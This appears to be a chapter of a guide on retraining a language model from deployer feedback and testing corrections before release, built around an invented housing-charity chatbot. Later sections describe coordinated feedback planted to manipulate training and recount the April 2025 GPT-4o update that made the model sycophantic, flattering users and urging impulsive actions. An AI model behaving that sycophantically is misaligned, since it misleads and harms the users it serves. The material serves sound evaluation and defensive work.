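SDPO does not separately check whether a comment is true. If a caseworker still uses last year's rule and comments that type A tenants have 21 days, the teacher may follow the comment, and training would then make "21" more likely. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be unable to learn from misleading feedback, but a confident false comment could also make the model worse. Methods that score the second attempt have some protection, since a wrong comment leads to a wrong answer that a good grader marks down. Praise can mislead too. If the tenant typed "thank you" after reading the 28-day answer, SDPO could make that answer more likely.

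A comment that the model can't interpret usually does less harm. If the charity writes "wrong track, see sheet 4" and the model doesn't know what sheet 4 is, the teacher's probabilities will likely stay close to the student's, and the model will learn very little. Small models misread comments more often. SDPO's advantage over GRPO was smaller for smaller models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

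The developer can check for both problems before training by putting the comment in the prompt, having the model answer the question again, and asking a caseworker whether the new answer is right. If it isn't, the comment needs rewriting or the record needs a full correction. This check is slightly too strict, because Hübotter and colleagues found that a model could learn through repeated training to solve programming problems that the teacher couldn't solve at first. But those runs had a new error message after every attempt, and no caseworker could give feedback that often.

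Comments that reflect one person's taste are harder to catch, because the model can follow them and its new answer does what the person wanted. Buening and colleagues simulated a user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 interactions, an LLM judge given the same preferences chose the trained Qwen3-4B's answers over the original model's more than 85% of the time. When they reversed the simulated user's tastes, the model soon adapted to the new ones. This is helpful if the model serves only that user, but a developer that trains one model for everybody would pass that user's tastes on to all its deployers.

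Some preferences expressed in comments also become self-reinforcing during training. When the favourable comments used by Luo and colleagues included praise for concise answers, the model's answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable. The researchers had to remove comments about length.

Buening and colleagues warn that SDPO can't distinguish well-meant messages from attempts to manipulate the model. For example, a letting agency that repeatedly objected to advice about challenging evictions would give the teacher clear, consistent comments. Buening and colleagues suggest that the teacher's prompt could include principles for interpreting such feedback, but they don't report testing this.

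## Testing the corrected model and deciding on release

A retrained model may repeat the fault in different words or make a new error where the old version was right. The developer has to check for both before release. The deployer's report is the best place to start because it contains a question the old version got wrong.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safety testing of its flagship model, includes a test of this kind. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as factually wrong, removed identifying details and tested the new model on them. It measured how often the model made any factual error and how often it repeated the error the user had reported. Astra did both less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer needs both measures because a housing chatbot that no longer says "28 days" might give another wrong figure, such as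 "21 days".

### From a report to a test

In the invented charity example, the feedback record has most of what a test needs. After a caseworker rewrites the question without private details, the developer runs it repeatedly on the old version of the model. If the old version answers correctly every time, the rewrite removed whatever triggered the error, and the test can't show that a new version fixed it.

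A model can learn the answer to one question without learning the rule, so the test also needs variants. It needs cases where the behaviour should stay the same, too. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026), a study of how models handle users' stored preferences, labels each preference "apply" or "suppress" depending on the situation. The same labels work for a correction:

| Test question | A passing answer | New rule |
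| --- | --- | --- |
| "I've had an eviction notice. How long have I got?" | Gives both deadlines and asks which tenancy it is | Apply |
| The same question in Somali, or misspelt on a phone | The same | Apply |
| The tenant pastes in a notice that shows she has type A | Says 14 days without asking | Suppress the question |
| The tenant says she has type B | Says 28 days without asking | Suppress the question |
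| A question about a deadline that is the same for everyone | Gives the date without asking | Suppress |
| A request for a letter about a broken boiler | Writes the letter and leaves tenancy types out | Suppress |
| A shop's customer asks how long she has to return a kettle | Answers the question | Suppress |

A pass criterion should be specific enough that two people applying it independently reach the same verdict. "Handles the deadline well" is too loose, while "names no single deadline unless the tenant has stated her tenancy" is specific enough. The charity then has to approve the criteria, because some depend on things only a deployer knows. For instance, the developer might accept an answer that asks about the tenancy before giving a date, but the charity might reject it because many tenants close the chat before replying.

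The developer also has to keep the tests out of training, which is difficult when both come from the same reports. If one variant of a question goes into training and another into the test, the model can pass by recalling the first. Dividing the reports before anyone writes variants is safer. With four reports of the wrong deadline, two could supply training examples and the other two tests. The developer can also reserve one kind of variation, such as pasted notices, for testing.

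Test questions can also leak into training indirectly. Each time the developer studies the failures and retrains to remove them, the model fits those particular questions a little better. The developer can avoid this by keeping a second set of questions that is used only for the final decision.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, the medical test that Gunjal and colleagues used for their rubric-trained models, is a large-scale example of expert-written criteria. OpenAI released it in 2025. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) reports that its 5,000 conversations come with 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians across 60 countries. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. For example, an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The score is the sum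 of the points divided by the highest possible total.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used 3,611 of the questions to test Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the Overviews made it. The overall score doesn't show how often this happened, so a release test needs to count dangerous errors separately.

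GPT-4.1, a language model, grades the answers, and researchers compare its verdicts with physicians' using a measure called macro-F1. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the criteria that an answer meets and one for those it doesn't. The F1 score for met criteria is the harmonic mean of the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are right and the share of met criteria that the grader found. The score for unmet criteria is calculated the same way. As *LiveMedBench* (2026) explains, plain accuracy can mislead when one verdict is much more common. If an answer meets 90 of 100 criteria, a grader that marks everything as met is 90% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.47.

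Agnoli and colleagues found a macro-F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and physicians on 3,000 examples, and 0.681 between one physician and another. As a grader, GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with a physician about as well as a second physician would, though physicians don't agree with each other especially well. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, also uses agreement between doctors as the reference point for its grader, and measured it on 82,500 pairs of verdicts. For housing advice, two caseworkers would have to grade the same answers before anyone could say whether a model grades well enough.

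Good average agreement doesn't guarantee that a grader's verdicts depend on each criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria and found that the verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. A developer can run the same check by changing "gives the right deadline" to "gives the wrong deadline".

The scores below come from OpenAI, which tested its own models. HealthBench Professional covers tasks that clinicians do.

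| Test (adjusted for length) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

Adjusting for length changes which model scores higher. Long answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so on HealthBench OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.5 led Astra 58.4 to 56.9 because its answers were about 550 characters longer on average.

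OpenAI also believes the original HealthBench is close to a "noise ceiling" for the best models, which would make further gains hard to tell from grading errors. The company corrected Astra's scores 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the test. An unexpected change in a score may therefore come from the test rather than the model.

Liu and Liu point out that most of the conversations are synthetic and 85% are in English, so they may lack the phrasing and changes of subject found in real ones. Tests built from deployers' reports use real wording but cover only the faults that somebody noticed.

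### Criteria that change during grading

People who write pass criteria in advance often change their minds about them once they see the model's outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps people build automatic checks. EvalGen suggests criteria and drafts several versions of a check for each. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the versions whose results best match those marks.

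Nine practitioners used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes on a model that picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. They added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output and reinterpreted the ones they had, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. For example, two people required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided after more reading that it was enough for most of them to be. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks.

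People can also agree on the wording of a criterion but mean different things by it. Everyone wanted a rule against hashtags, but one person meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, and another meant that it should write "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and suited only the second person. The charity should therefore approve criteria by grading real answers with them, rather than by reading the text alone.

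Choosing the criteria by hand produced better checks in one of two tests. For product descriptions, four checks from EvalGen, where people choose the criteria, caught 73% of the bad outputs. Nine checks from a fully automatic system caught 49%, with the same rate of false alarms. For summaries of medical calls, both systems caught only a third of the bad outputs, though EvalGen used fewer checks.

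Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because each new kind of output can raise a new question. Their study, forty minutes with nine people, was too short and small to establish that, but later work takes the problem seriously. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) warns that gains from tuning a system to one round of human ratings may disappear when people's standards change. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) derives scoring rules from outputs, but adds that people have to compare outputs with different scores to learn which criteria separate them. *RubricCraft* (2026) looks for criteria where several attempts at a task diverge.

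A developer can allow for drift in the grading criteria without letting it decide the result. Caseworkers could grade about 20 answers from the old and new versions, the number one EvalGen participant suggested, without knowing which version wrote each answer, and revise the criteria as they go. The charity and the developer then fix the criteria before the final test. If someone finds a serious gap after that, the graders have to mark both versions again under the new wording. Otherwise the developer could keep adjusting the criteria until its preferred version passed.

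### How many test cases are enough

Suppose the old version passes 80% of the tests and the developer hopes the new one passes 90%. The number of independent cases needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For 80% and 90% this is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01, or about 200 cases per version. Smaller improvements need many more:

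| Old pass rate | New pass rate | Cases per version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 95% | About 75 |
| 80% | 90% | About 200 |
| 80% | 85% | About 900 |
| 98% | 99% | About 2,300 |

Asking both versions the same questions reduces the number of questions needed. If 12% of the questions go from fail to pass and 2% go from pass to fail, the pass rate still rises by 10 points, but about 110 questions are enough to detect it. It also shows which 2% went from pass to fail, and somebody should read those one by one.

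The test cases have to be independent, and variants of one report are not. Suppose 200 test questions consist of ten variants from each of 20 reports. If results within a report have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 questions provide only as much information as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 36, independent ones. Similarly, running each question several times improves the estimate for that question but doesn't show how the model performs in situations the test doesn't include.

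For a fault that could lead to someone losing their home, the developer will want to see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 60 cases, that chance falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. So even if the model passes all 60 cases, its true failure rate could still be up to about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cases with no failures.

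The charity originally found the wrong deadline in 4 of 60 eviction conversations, or 6.7%, so an upper limit of 5% on the error rate in ordinary conversations would not be very reassuring. The tenant's exact question is a more sensitive test because it produced the error in 7 of 10 reruns. Sixty clean reruns would be overwhelming evidence that the model now answers that question differently, but very weak evidence about its answers to other people. Similarly, OpenAI's Astra never attacked either of two planted targets in a security test, but the company says this doesn't show the model would respect every boundary in real use.

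Checking many unrelated abilities makes false alarms more likely. If the developer runs 20 independent checks at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A single bad result is a reason to repeat that check on new questions before blaming the correction.

### Corrections that spread too far

"Ask about the tenancy first" is good advice for one kind of question, but a model that applied it everywhere would ask about the tenancy even when someone only wanted a letter about her boiler. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem and proposes C3PO, a training method that limits where a comment takes effect.

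One of their comments says that the model should answer specific Python coding questions with code only. GPT-4 turns the comment into prompts where it applies, such as a request to write a queue in Python, and near misses, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. A third set of prompts, from an existing dataset, has nothing to do with the comment. For prompts where the comment applies, the model rewrites its own answer to follow it, and training prefers the rewrite to the original. For the other two sets, training uses the model's original answers as examples to imitate:

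loss = DPO loss (comment applies) + λ₁ × fine-tuning loss (unrelated) + λ₂ × fine-tuning loss (near misses)

Here λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training protects the model's existing behaviour.

Stephan and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B with 100 comments. They wrote half, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. In the table, the first score (−1 to 1) measures how much better the model followed the comment where it applied. The second (0 to 1) measures how much the model's behaviour changed where it should have stayed the same.

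| Method | Follows the comment where it applies | Changes where it should not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Comment in the prompt, reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on the rewritten answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus unchanged answers to other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

C3PO kept 83% of the benefit of putting the comment in the prompt and removed 70% of the unwanted change. DPO without the protective terms did worst on both scores, so a developer that trains on preference pairs from corrections has particular reason to add cases that should stay the same. But when the researchers protected unrelated prompts too strongly, by forcing the model to match its original word probabilities on them, it followed the comments much less well where they applied.

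The experiment used one small model from 2023, and most of the comments concerned style or format. GPT-4 wrote the prompts and scored most of the answers, so if it misunderstood a comment's scope, the error could have affected both. A caseworker who supplies the near misses herself would remove that weakness.

Later work suggests that fine-tuning generally affects behaviour outside the training domain. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) cites experiments in which training on insecure computer code made models misbehave on questions unrelated to coding, and training on outdated bird names made them behave in other ways as if it were the 19th century. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that the amount a model learns in the training domain predicts how far the behaviour spreads to another domain. This relationship was about the same across model families and sizes. Changing the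 usual training settings or adding regularisation, which discourages large changes, generally reduced the spread only by reducing the learning too. Updating only the last three layers of the network could preserve the learning without the unsafe spread.

That result concerns methods that update the whole model. C3PO trained a small set of added weights and used examples of where a comment doesn't apply, so the result doesn't show that C3PO fails. It is still a reason to check after every correction, whatever the training settings, whether the change has spread to cases where it doesn't apply.

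Training a correction under the charity's system instructions may not confine it to the charity either. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) shows that fine-tuning without system instructions can widen the effect of later fine-tuning with them, even when the two rounds teach different behaviour. The developer should therefore test the kettle question and others like it under several deployers' instructions, and with no system instructions.

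A correction can be applied too widely even if the model's weights don't change. *BenchPreS* (2026) tested models that keep users' preferences in memory, and found that models that applied preferences more often where appropriate also applied them more often where inappropriate. Neither better reasoning nor prompting the models to be selective fully corrected this. If the charity adds a temporary instruction about tenancies, the model with that instruction needs the same tests as a retrained model.

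### Planted and coordinated feedback

Some reporters want to change a model for their own benefit, like the letting agency that objects to advice about challenging evictions. Training on written comments may be especially vulnerable to their feedback because models can learn to follow any critique, even a wrong one, as the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns.

Ordinary testing can miss the effect of such reports because the change may affect only one narrow subject, which a general test barely covers. Also, if the same people's reports supply both the training examples and the tests, a model that has learned their view will pass. To guard against this, the developer can take the tests for a disputed subject from sources that did not contribute to the training data, and have an independent expert check the pass criteria against the actual rule.

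Before training, the developer can count independent organisations instead of messages, so that 200 reports sent by one agency through 200 accounts count as one source. Sudden bursts of reports, nearly identical wording and new accounts that comment on a single subject are reasons to look more closely, but they don't prove bad faith. A tenants' union might ask its members to report a real fault on the same day, in words it suggested, so someone still has to check whether the reports are right.

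If the developer still suspects that some reports were meant to manipulate the model, it can train one copy with those reports and one without, then compare their answers on the subject the reports cover. This requires a record of which reports went into each training run. With the same record, the developer can remove the reports and retrain if it discovers the manipulation after release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

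The best-documented case of user feedback contributing to a bad release is an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, describes how the update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

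The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal to reinforcement learning, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users can rate agreeable answers more highly, so their ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

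The warning signs before launch were weak. Results on standard tests with fixed sets of questions generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their behaviour with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. OpenAI's own expert testers also talked to the model, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

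OpenAI had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' impressions. It launched the model because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night OpenAI changed the system instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

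OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a poor personality, can block a launch. This applies even if the evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B tests look good.
- Hands-on testing gets more weight in the final decision, and some updates go first to volunteers who give direct feedback.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process, alongside better standard tests, better A/B tests and closer checks against the company's published principles for model behaviour.
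- The company announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The A/B test and the new reward signal shared a weakness because both depended heavily on what users liked at the time. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval. More participants would have made the result more precise without removing that bias. The testers made far fewer remarks, but they were comparing the model with a standard of good behaviour, so their remarks could reveal things the ratings could not.

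A written objection shouldn't always outweigh a count. "Slightly off" doesn't identify a fault, and OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. The testers were also its own staff, not deployers. OpenAI could still have treated the remark as a reason to investigate. It could have asked the testers for example conversations, worked out what the conversations had in common and measured how often it happened in both versions. That might have delayed the launch by a few days.

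The episode also doesn't show that thumbs ratings were the main cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, said only that each change may have contributed, and published no comparison of versions with and without each change. It still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The episode shows more clearly that developers have to test the combined model as well as each change, because changes that are harmless on their own can cause harm together.

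### A release rule for the wrong deadline

The charity and the developer should agree on a release rule before either sees the results, when nobody yet has a launch to defend. For the fault in the constructed example, the rule could require all of the following:

| Check | Requirement for release |
| --- | --- |
| Eviction deadline, tenancy not stated | No answer gives one deadline for everybody in 60 questions from 60 different past cases |
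| Eviction deadline, tenancy stated | No wrong deadline in another 60 questions, split between type A and type B |
| Other deployers' ordinary tasks | On 1,000 questions, the results rule out a fall of more than 2 points in the pass rate |
| Written warnings from caseworkers and testers | Somebody has looked into each one, then added a test or recorded why none is needed |

The third check is achievable if few answers change. If 2% of the 1,000 answers get better and 2% get worse, the 95% confidence interval for the overall change is about plus or minus 1.2 percentage points.

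The first two checks are strict. A version that makes the error only 1% of the time would fail each of them 45% of the time. The developer can't keep rerunning a failed check until the model passes, because it would eventually pass by luck. The developer has to find the cause, make a change and test again with new questions.

Delaying the release also does harm, because the old version is still giving some tenants the wrong deadline. In the meantime, the charity can limit this harm with its instruction to ask about the tenancy first, provided the old version passes the first two checks with that instruction in place. If it doesn't, the charity should stop the chatbot from answering questions about eviction deadlines and send those tenants to a caseworker. With either measure in place, the charity doesn't have to release a new version that isn't good enough yet just because it is much better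 than the old one.

After release, caseworkers check real eviction conversations. If the charity checks 60 a month, it needs five months to reach the 300 error-free cases that would put the failure rate below about 1%. Five similar charities could reach 300 in one month, as long as they use the same version and criteria. The developer keeps the old version available throughout. If caseworkers confirm even one wrong deadline, the charity goes back to the last arrangement that passed while the developer finds out whether the error is a rare mistake or the old fault.

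The developer also owes an answer to everyone who reported the fault. A constructed note to the charity might read:

> We reproduced the wrong eviction deadline you reported. It came from the model, not from your leaflet. The version released today asks about the tenancy before giving a single deadline. It made no errors on 60 new questions of this kind, so it could still be wrong up to about 5% of the time. We have not tested it on notices in Somali. We suggest keeping your own instruction in place until you have tried the new version without it. If you find another wrong deadline, please could you send it to us with the version number?

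The note gives the number of tests and lists what the developer didn't test, so the charity can decide how closely to monitor the new version. Other housing deployers need the same information even if they never reported the fault, because their systems may have it too. The developer should also tell any organisation whose request it turned down what new evidence would lead it to reconsider.

The corrected model doesn't help tenants who have already read the wrong answer, "28 days", so the developer should list the affected versions and the dates they were in use. The charity can then search its logs for eviction questions from those dates and phone the tenants who still have time to respond.
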